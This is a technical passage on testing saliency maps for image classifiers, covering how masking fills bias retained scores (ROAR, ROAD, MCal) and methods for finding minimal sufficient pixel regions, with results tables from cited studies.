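A classifier learns from whole photographs, so a photograph with a fifth of its pixels intact and the rest black is unlike anything it was trained on. If the retained score drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the second effect can be large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

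A classifier's output can depend on the fill, the edges where image and fill meet, and the outline of the mask, as well as on the kept pixels. All of these change with the cut-off. Lowering it shrinks the filled area and may change the outline from a blob around a beak to the shape of a whole bird, and then to a large rounded patch. The amount of edge depends on how scattered the region is. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a disc covering 10% of the area has a boundary of about 320 pixel sides, while the same number of isolated pixels has about 20,000.

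### Predictions that come from the mask

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the problem its usual name, missingness bias, meaning the distortion in a model's predictions caused by how a tester imitates missing pixels. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked some out. A ResNet-50 then labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. When they removed a random half of the patches, its predictions over the whole test set were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Removing the least salient patches first should have had little effect, but it also changed predictions quickly.

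*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking and compares it with flat fills. Layer masking blanks out the hidden area again at each layer of the network and pads the border with averages of neighbouring values, so that the network processes only the visible part. The table gives the area under the curve of ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of patches removed.

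| Masking | Random patches first | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Mean colour | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With either flat fill, removing random patches hurts the network more than removing the most salient ones. Taken at face value, this would mean the saliency map is worse than chance. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the result to random patches leaving scattered dark squares that look like a maze or a crossword, whereas salient patches usually lie together. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches hurts the network more than removing random ones, as expected.

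The bias can also get into a map before anyone applies a cut-off, because LIME computes its scores by filling in superpixels or patches. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did.

### A bird-shaped hole

Suppose the retained region follows the outline of a bird, and everything outside it is black. If the feathers inside were replaced by an even grey, the picture would still show a bird's silhouette, and the classifier might predict a bird from that alone. Removing the region has a similar problem, since it leaves a bird-shaped hole.

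Balasubramanian and Feizi took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, covered each object with a mask of exactly the same shape, and measured how often the network still gave the right class. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the outline. The rearranged mask usually uncovers part of the object, so accuracy should rise. It rose less with a black or mean-colour fill than with layer masking, partly because the intact mask with those fills had already helped the network. It helped most with objects such as sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are often about as black or grey as the fill.

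For some birds, a black-filled hole led the network to predict the wrong species. The network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee eater for a kite or a vulture. The two kinds of error bias the test in opposite directions. An obelisk-shaped grey hole keeps the score for "obelisk" high, so the removed region looks less necessary than it was. A grouse-shaped black hole lowers the score for "prairie grouse" more than losing the pixels alone would, so the region looks more necessary than it was.

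In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much a mask can reveal about an image's class without any image content. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and trained a network only on black-and-white masks marking the top-ranked pixels of each photograph's saliency map. With one kind of map, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This shows that the masks contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary classifier, which hasn't been trained on masks, would use it.

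They also separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked and filled image, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what a tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who already had the filled image. With a flat fill, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is close to zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the result.

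The region's outline probably leaks the most information about the class at the cut-off where it traces the object, which is also where localisation accuracy is best. Regions built from superpixels leak more than a rounded Grad-CAM patch, whose outline shows little beyond position and size. A simple control is to keep the outline and fill the inside with a second flat colour. If the classifier still scores the class highly, the score it gave with the original pixels in place is weak evidence about those pixels.

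### What each fill leaves behind

The last two columns of this table give the likely error in using the retained score to measure what the kept pixels contribute, though there are exceptions.

| Fill | Removes | Leaves or adds | Small region kept | Large region kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All content | Dark areas, hard edges | Usually too low | Near correct for compact holes, too low for scattered ones |
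| Mean colour | All content | Flat areas, often softer edges | Too low, usually by less | As for black |
| Blur | Fine detail | Average colours and layout | Too high | Slightly too high |
| Noisy interpolation | Detail far from kept pixels | A smooth estimate from neighbours | Too high if scattered, often too low if compact | Too high, since small holes almost vanish |
| Generated content | The original pixels | Plausible new content | Unpredictable | Too high if the generator redraws what was hidden |

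Flat fills have the advantage of completely removing the original content they cover, but no single colour is neutral for every classifier. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses the ImageNet mean, a brownish grey, for ordinary photographs, but has to compute separate values for each band of its satellite images because their scale is different.

Blur keeps the picture closer to a photograph but leaves evidence in place. *Hide and Seek* points out that a region's average colour mostly survives, and that some colour also bleeds across the mask's edge if the software blurs the whole image before combining it with the original. In a retained-score test, this bleeding puts a faint halo of the kept region into the fill. Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the class of completely blurred photographs by eye. The ResNet's missingness bias was smaller with blur than with flat colours but did not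 go away. Trędowicz and colleagues mix a distorted copy of the image into their blur, partly to stop the mask optimisation from exploiting the colour and texture that blurring leaves.

Rong and colleagues designed noisy interpolation to fill in missing pixels for ROAD. Each missing pixel is set to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averages. The filled pixels are much harder to detect than flat ones.

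A generative model can produce a fill that looks like part of a real photograph. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the most relevant pixels with content typical of the classifier's second choice. The generator works poorly on isolated pixels, so the method replaces whole patches. It covers at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. A test that keeps only a small region has to fill far more than half the image.

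A generated fill can also leak the outline of the removed region. *HD-Painter* (2023) reports that one such generator, given a precise mask of a recognisable shape, tends to ignore its text prompt and paint whatever fits the shape. It may therefore fill a bird-shaped hole with a bird. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise a similar worry that a generator may redraw a dog's hidden snout. *IBO* (2024) reduces this risk for microscope images of tissue by training its generator only on samples without cancer, so it fills a removed tumour with healthy tissue. For most ImageNet classes, it is not obvious what the image would look like without the evidence.

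These differences can change a comparison between methods. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced blur with the mean colour in their test on product photographs, the ranking of the methods changed, even though they used the same 120 photographs. With the mean colour, however, no method's advantage over a random map was clearly different from zero, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

### Dropping patches instead of filling them

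A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every position must have a value. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the tokens of the hidden patches instead of filling those patches in.

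Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the removed patches in a small vision transformer, ViT-S. For the flatworm, the model either kept its prediction or gave a related one, such as sea slug. Its predictions over the test set stayed spread across the classes even with half of the patches removed. Some of the difference comes from the architecture, because blacking out patches also affected the transformer less than the ResNet. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

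Dropping tokens also interacts with the cut-off, because the edge of a region seldom follows the patch grid. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch should be hidden. Take the smooth bump with $\sigma=30$ from earlier, centred in the image at a point where four patches meet. At a cut-off of 0.2, the region covers 18.1% of the image, but the 24 patches that lie wholly inside it cover only 12.2%. At 0.5, the region covers 7.8%, and the four patches inside it cover 2.0%. At 0.8, no patch fits inside the region, so the transformer would receive no patches. Keeping every patch that touches the region would instead include area outside it. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network still has access to a coarse version of the outline.

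### Correcting the output

Blacking out patches can still badly bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, on brain scans and found that hiding irrelevant patches could change its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Predictions drifted further towards "healthy" as they hid more patches. With such a classifier, black fill makes the retained score too low for a scan labelled "tumor" and too high for one labelled "healthy".

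Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and corrects its output. If $z$ is the list of class scores before the softmax, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of offsets. Sridhar and colleagues fit both on pairs of clean and masked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local solutions to get stuck in. Two classes need only six parameters. A thousand classes need about a million, and the paper then recommends a simpler $W$ or a penalty against overfitting. Because the bias changes with the amount hidden, the best version uses a separate correction for each level of masking.

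To measure the bias, they compare the share of clean images assigned to each class, $p_c$, with the share of masked images, $q_c$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The tests cover brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, all with ViT-B/16. They also cover medical questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and tables of patient data with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The image results include a divergence of 0.170 for an unmodified classifier and 0.009 with MCal. For a classifier that divides clean images evenly between two classes, these values correspond to splits of about 78 to 22 and 57 to 43 on masked images. Fine-tuning the whole network on masked images gave divergences of 0.027 for the X-rays, 0.022 for breast tissue and 0.0007 for the brain scans. MCal often did better than full fine-tuning, which takes far more computation, and better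 than transformers modified to ignore the hidden patches, but full fine-tuning did very well on the brain scans.

MCal takes so little compute that anyone with access to the class scores could try it, but it covers only part of what someone testing one highlighted region needs to know. The divergence compares class totals, so it would be zero if ten scans wrongly switched from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others switched the other way. Sridhar and colleagues also fit the correction on randomly hidden patches, and a compact region cut from a saliency map may produce a different bias. It seems safest to report the retained score both with and without the correction.

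### Retraining: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues trained networks on masked images so that such images would be familiar to them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the masked training images and measures their accuracy on the masked test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. The full study needed 540 modified data sets, with five networks trained on each.

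Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on an artificial problem with 16 input features, only four of which mattered. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

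On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, which is closer to testing a retained region. The methods' scores were then so similar that the test hardly distinguished between them.

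A retrained network is a different network. Jain and colleagues call it a surrogate and warn that findings about it may not hold for the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels very likely carried information that the original network also used. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

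Retraining can test what information the pixels carry, but it is weaker evidence of what a particular classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises grouse by the grass behind them. A network retrained on the birds alone would probably do well, although the original never used the birds. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a formal version with two pixels, only the first of which determines the label. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it contains no information about the model it is supposed to explain.

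They also found that the shape of the mask strongly affects accuracy after retraining. With 90% of each bird photograph removed at random, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed one rectangle. Neither mask used any information from a classifier. Blurring a saliency map makes its top pixels clump together, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may be due to clumping.

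### Avoiding the retraining: ROAD

Rong and colleagues designed RemOve And Debias (ROAD) to leak less information through the mask and to avoid training new networks. It fills in the removed pixels with noisy interpolation and runs the original classifier on the result. To check ROAD, they ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the test. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

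| Comparison | Flat fill | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a flat value, changing the order of removal or whether the classifier was retrained could produce a practically unrelated ranking. Interpolation removed much of the disagreement and cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds.

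But two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The gain in consistency also may not carry over to other settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* tested a wider mix of models and data sets, and ROAD did no better than simple baselines.

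### When fills disagree

No fill is neutral, so a careful tester uses at least two that tend to err in opposite directions, such as the mean colour and blur. Each fill needs its own control region of matching area and shape. In each cell below, the first number is the retained score of the highlighted region and the second is the control's; all the numbers are invented.

| Case | Mean colour | Blur | What becomes of the claim of support |
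|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.35 | It stands, at a level of 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.30 | It narrows |
| 3 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.80 | It fails |
| 4 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.55 | It fails |

In case 1, the scores from the two fills differ by 0.28, but the region scores clearly higher than its control with both, and the lower figure is the one to quote. In case 2, the region supports the class only when the rest of the image keeps its rough colours and layout, which is still a finding about the region as long as the caption mentions the condition. In case 3, the blurred image supports the class wherever the sharp window is, so the high score is almost no evidence about the highlighted pixels. In case 4, the region scores higher than its control with one fill and lower with the other, and there is no reason to believe the favourable result.

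A low score under a flat fill counts against a region only if the classifier can handle that fill. If replacing just a few unimportant patches with the fill breaks the prediction, the classifier can't handle it, and the low score is uninformative. A high score from the outline alone is a more serious problem because it undermines any claim about the pixels inside, even when the fills agree closely.

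The fills may also agree at some region sizes and disagree at others. If they agree when 20% of the image is visible but disagree at 5%, the claim holds for the 20% region and shouldn't appear under a picture of the 5% region.

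## What does the smallest sufficient region show?

The tests so far start with a region and measure its retained score. One can also fix the retained score and look for the smallest region that reaches it. For a given map, this means finding the target score on the insertion curve and reading off the fraction of the image needed to reach it. In the earlier comparison of two invented maps with equal AUCs, map A reaches a score of 0.50 with 9% of the image and map B with 4%. For a score of 0.80, map A needs 18% and map B needs 30%. The choice of score therefore determines the size of the region and, in this example, which map looks more compact.

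A program can also search without a map, by trying out regions on the classifier and keeping the smallest one that passes a retained-score test. SEAMS does roughly this, using a penalty on mask size. A region found this way has already passed the test, whereas a region cut from a Grad-CAM map may never have been tested.

### Removing pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced the sufficient input subset, or SIS. It is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

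$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ set to the average value, and $\tau$ is a confidence level that the user picks. They find it by backward selection:

1. Mask each visible pixel on its own and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the highest probability, and add it to a list.
3. Repeat until no pixel is visible.
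4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches $\tau$.

Removal continues until the image is blank because the probability can fall below $\tau$ and then recover, so stopping at the first drop could miss a smaller region.

The region is minimal only in the sense that removing any single pixel from it would bring the probability below $\tau$. Step 2 had chosen the last pixel restored because its removal would lower the probability least, and even that removal brought the probability below $\tau$. But the search never undoes earlier removals, so a smaller region may exist among the combinations it didn't try.

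To find more evidence, Carter and colleagues mask the first region and search the remaining pixels, repeating this until those pixels can no longer reach $\tau$. The method returns no region if the blank image already reaches $\tau$. This guards against treating pixels as evidence for a class that the fill produces by itself.

Backward selection takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for a 299 by 299 image. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, for large photographs. This version uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, and removes 100 pixels at a time. The program still checks the final region on the classifier, so the region is sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

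### Fixing the area first

A search over separate pixels tends to return scattered dots. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, allow only smooth masks, partly because unrestricted searches tend to find patterns that trick the network. For a given area $a$, they look for the mask that gives the highest class score, and then they take the smallest area that reaches a set score $\Phi_0$:

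$$m_a=\underset{m\in\mathcal M,\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\ \Phi(m\otimes x),\qquad a^*=\min\{a:\Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of smooth masks, $m\otimes x$ is the image $x$ with everything outside the mask $m$ blurred, and $\Phi$ is the class score before the softmax. An earlier method combined the score, the mask's area and its smoothness in a weighted sum, so the result depended on the weights the user chose.

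To hold the mask's area at $a$ during optimisation, Fong and colleagues sort its values from lowest to highest and penalise any difference from a target list, in which a share $1-a$ of the values are 0 and the rest are 1. The penalty also pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

By default, $\Phi_0$ is the score of the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, a mask that keeps about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole photograph. Removing about 20% instead gives about the same score as blurring the image completely.

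No smaller smooth mask can reach $\Phi_0$, provided the optimisation finds the best mask at every area, which gradient methods can't guarantee. Fong and colleagues also try only six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so an image that needs 11% gets a region of 20%. They report that the score rose steadily with area, up to $a^*$, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This test is easy to pass with so few areas. If $a^*$ is 20%, there is only one pair of smaller areas to compare.

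### The cut-off becomes a confidence level

Both methods set the cut-off on the classifier's output instead of on the map. If this cut-off is raised, fewer regions qualify, so the smallest qualifying region either stays the same size or grows.

Backward selection uses the same pixel order for every level, so the region for a lower level lies inside the region for a higher one. Extremal perturbations optimise a separate mask for each area, so the 5% mask need not lie inside the 10% mask. Raising the level can therefore move the region to another part of the picture, whereas lowering the cut-off on a fixed map can only add pixels to the region.

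Some authors require the region to reach a fixed probability, others a share of the full image's probability, and others only that the class still ranks first. If the full image scores 0.46 and the region must keep 90% of that, it needs only 0.414, and another class could be ahead with 0.50. If the class only has to rank first among 1,000 classes, its probability could in theory be barely above 0.001.

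Even a fixed probability means different things for different networks. Carter and colleagues recalibrated three networks with temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant before the softmax so that confidence better matches accuracy, without changing the predicted class. The table gives the average region size at a confidence level of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and how many of the 10,000 test images reach that level.

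| Network | Region before | Region after | Images before | Images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 7,829 | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 8,596 | 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 9,048 | 23 |

The averages before and after recalibration cover different images, and 23 images are too few to say much about VGG16. The change is still in the expected direction, because these networks were overconfident and recalibration makes 0.99 harder to reach.

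### Regions that people can't recognise

In that table, a region covering 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 image has only about 26 pixels, which look like scattered dots to a person. Carter and colleagues called it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels with no recognisable content.

For their main experiment, they kept the top 5% of pixels from backward selection, which is 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero.

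| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Full images | Chosen 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The ordinary networks lost almost no accuracy when shown only the chosen pixels, and on average they were slightly more confident than on the full images. With random pixels, their accuracy fell to chance. Four people who labelled 100 images showing only the chosen pixels got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people on full CIFAR-10 images. The four reached 40.0% when 30% of the pixels were visible and 68.2% when half were.

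For ImageNet images that an Inception v3 network classified with at least 90% confidence, it needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90%. The average ranged by class from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In one picture of a pizza, the region lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In pictures of traffic lights and street signs, the region was sky.

Carter and colleagues then checked whether the small regions were just a product of overconfident networks. They trained new networks on the chosen pixels alone (fourth row of the table). These networks did nearly as well as networks trained on full images, so the researchers concluded that the pixels carry real statistical signals that hold across the benchmark.

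This argument has a gap, because the search picks pixels that preserve the first network's prediction, even on the test images. The choice of pixels may therefore encode that network's answer, much as Rong and colleagues found that masks alone can reveal the class. The results across architectures fit this reading. A ResNet20 gets 92.5% right when trained and tested on full photographs, but 94.9% on the 5% subsets chosen for a ResNet18, which is almost exactly the ResNet18's own score. A network would be unlikely to do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless the selection passed on the ResNet18's predictions. Similarly, ResNet18s trained on a ResNet20's subsets reach only 92.5%, the same as the ResNet20 on full photographs.

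The control provides even weaker evidence on ImageNet. New Inception v3 networks reached 71.4% accuracy on chosen subsets of 10% of the pixels and 64.5% on random ones, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on which pixels were chosen. When the right class only had to be among the top five guesses, random subsets did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%.

The regions also transfer poorly between networks trained on full images. The search chose pixels for one ResNet18, which classified 94.8% of the resulting CIFAR-10 subsets correctly. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% correctly, while a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%.

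This suggests that the search partly finds the peculiarities of one network. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the network's output guides the search through them. In that respect the subsets resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Carter and colleagues stress that, unlike in adversarial examples, every kept pixel has its original value. But the search also chooses which 973 pixels to blank out, which gives it many ways to create a pattern that wasn't in the photograph.

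An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so a region that is sufficient only because of one network's peculiarities is less likely to be enough for the ensemble. The ensemble's regions were larger than those of its members. Regions also grew when the networks were trained and run with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out.

These results show that a network can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise, but not that the same network ignores the other 95% of the pixels when given the full photograph.

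### A cluster that came from tie-breaking

Carter and colleagues also plotted where the 5% subsets lay across the CIFAR-10 test images. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom border. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding about the network, such as that it relies on the ground under animals and cars.

They traced the pixels left at the border to the search program. When a network is almost certain, masking any one of many pixels may leave the output unchanged, and the program still has to remove one of them. If it always removes the first tied pixel, counting from the top left, the bottom rows survive longest. To test this, they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs and repeated the search on 1,000 images. Noise this small can hardly affect anything except ties, yet the remaining pixels shifted from the border towards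 the centre.

The ImageNet result is open to a similar doubt. The regions clustered along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But they had used the faster gradient search there, and on CIFAR-10 that search also produced regions heavy in edge pixels, while the original search did not. They point out that both searches return sufficient regions. If so, a region's position depends on the search as well as the network, and the clustering is weak evidence that the network relies on backgrounds.

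### Fifteen networks in 2025

The CIFAR-10 networks of 2020 were small. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers, some with around a billion parameters. They used a tool called ReX to find the regions, which they call minimal sufficient pixel sets.

ReX divides the image into four parts and runs the classifier on every combination of them, with the other parts set to a constant. When a combination keeps the original class, ReX splits its parts further and tests again. After 20 rounds from different random divisions, each pixel has a score for its responsibility, roughly how much it contributed to keeping the class. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image in descending order of responsibility until the classifier ranks the original class first, whatever its probability.

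The table covers three networks for each architecture. ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, and EVA is a vision transformer designed for very large sizes. The overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The distance is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the other region. Both measures compare the region from the best network of each architecture with the region from EVA Giant, on images that all five networks labelled correctly.

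| Architecture | Average region | Accuracy | Overlap with EVA Giant | Distance from EVA Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% | 0.29 | 100 pixels |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% | – | – |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% | 0.25 | 99 pixels |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% | 0.17 | 86 pixels |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% | 0.14 | 139 pixels |

Some of the low overlap arises because the regions differ in size. If a region covering 5.4% of the image lay entirely inside one covering 23%, their Dice coefficient would be only 0.38. If both were placed at random, it would average about 0.09. The measured 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception V4 is therefore closer to chance than to the maximum. ConvNeXt-V2 and ViT Large overlap the most of any pair, at 0.30.

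Kelly and colleagues describe the large networks as "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. They also mention a more favourable explanation, that these networks handle masked images better. Region size alone can't separate the two explanations, because a network that is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, such as masked images, needs more of the photograph before it gives the original label, even if it uses the same evidence.

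Region sizes also aren't comparable between methods. Using ReX, Kelly and colleagues found that Inception V3 needed 23.9% of the image just to rank the class first, while the Inception v3 in the 2020 study needed only 9.1% to reach 90% confidence. The images differed, since the 2020 figure covers only confident predictions. But a search that can pick scattered pixels probably also needs fewer of them than ReX, whose responsibility scores tend to peak over one part of the image.

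The two studies also disagree about errors. In the 2020 study, correctly classified images had larger regions than misclassified ones at every confidence level. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse: after they allowed for differences between networks, misclassified images had regions larger by 2.6% of the image. This may be because a wrong label often scores only slightly higher than another label, so it takes more pixels to keep its score the highest. Region size needs to be checked for the particular network, search and confidence level before it is used as a sign of a correct prediction.

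### Sufficient, complete and adjustment pixels

A label can rank first even when the classifier's confidence in it is very low. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), a ResNet50 labels a full photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. A very small region of the photograph keeps the label, but with a confidence of 0.04.

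Kelly and Chockler therefore divide the image further. A complete region is sufficient, because it gives the original class on its own, and necessary, because hiding it makes that class lose first place. They can also require the classifier's confidence on the region alone to reach a fraction $\delta$ of its original confidence. To find such a region, they start with a blank image and the full photograph. They go down the ReX ranking, adding each pixel to the blank image and removing it from the photograph. They stop when the classifier gives the first image the original class with enough confidence and no longer gives the second image that class.

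The adjustment pixels are those added to the complete region until the confidence equals that of the full image to four decimal places. For the washbasin, the ResNet50 gives the complete region a confidence of 0.757 and labels the rest of the photograph "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels lowers the confidence to 0.60, even though the ResNet50 labels them "washbasin" when they are shown alone. Together, the complete region and the adjustment pixels cover 82% of the photograph.

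The class that the classifier assigns to the rest of the image, once a region is hidden, can be informative. When a complete region around the muzzle is hidden in a photograph of a colobus monkey, the classifier labels the image "guenon", another monkey. So the classifier used the hidden pixels to tell one kind of monkey from another, and the rest of the picture was enough for it to recognize a monkey.

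Across three networks and three image collections, the regions ReX found covered about 4% of the image when they had to preserve only the class, and about 53% when they also had to reproduce its exact confidence. A caption with the wording "used 4% of the image" omits the much larger region needed to reproduce the confidence.

Kelly and Chockler also ran the procedure with other rankings. LIME's ranking needed about 14% of the image to preserve the class. Grad-CAM's needed about 5% of a 224 by 224 image (about 2,560 pixels) on ResNet50, but about 61% (about 30,460 pixels) on the transformer Swin-T. They prove that finding exact minimal regions is computationally intractable in general, so "smallest" in this literature means the smallest a particular search found.

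A region that is sufficient when everything else is hidden can stop being sufficient when a few more pixels are shown. A ResNet50 labels one small region of a ladybird photograph "ladybug", but adding a handful of pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. With the full image, the label is "ladybug" again.

### One image, several smallest regions

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for all the small regions that support a prediction rather than only the best one. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. Their beam search starts from several highly ranked patches, tries adding other patches to each, keeps the highest-scoring combinations and repeats until they reach the 90% threshold.

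In 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough. When patches were chosen by Grad-CAM's ranking, this was true for only about half of the images. Shitole and colleagues show three different regions of a goldfinch photograph that each give a confident "goldfinch". *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) likewise shows three regions for a bee-eater and a ResNet50, at the same level but with superpixels instead of square patches.

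It is unclear how often an image has more than one separate sufficient region. With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image with no patch in common, and two as the most frequent number. But in their breakdown by image, 79% have one such region and 18% have two to four, which gives an average of about 1.2. Wider searches also found more regions, so the counts depend partly on how wide the search is. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports no multiple regions in its medical images, although ReX can find them.

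Hiding one of several sufficient regions may leave the prediction unchanged, as in the earlier example of the two birds. If adding pixels never removed the class, a necessary region would have to include part of every sufficient region, because any sufficient region left fully visible would preserve the prediction. In real classifiers, adding pixels sometimes does remove the class, as in the ladybird example. Even so, because an image can have several sufficient regions, the smallest one can be a poor guide to what would change the prediction.

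It also affects what people learn from the picture. Shitole and colleagues gave 60 students ten questions, each asking which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would score higher for the original class. Students with a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3 correct answers, hardly better than guessing. Those with a structured attention graph, which shows up to three minimal regions and how the score drops as patches disappear from each, averaged 8.6. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 57% accuracy with no explanation, so the single heatmaps did not help. The graph of score drops accounted for part of the benefit, since in a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw the regions without it did significantly worse than those who saw both.

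### One fill or every fill

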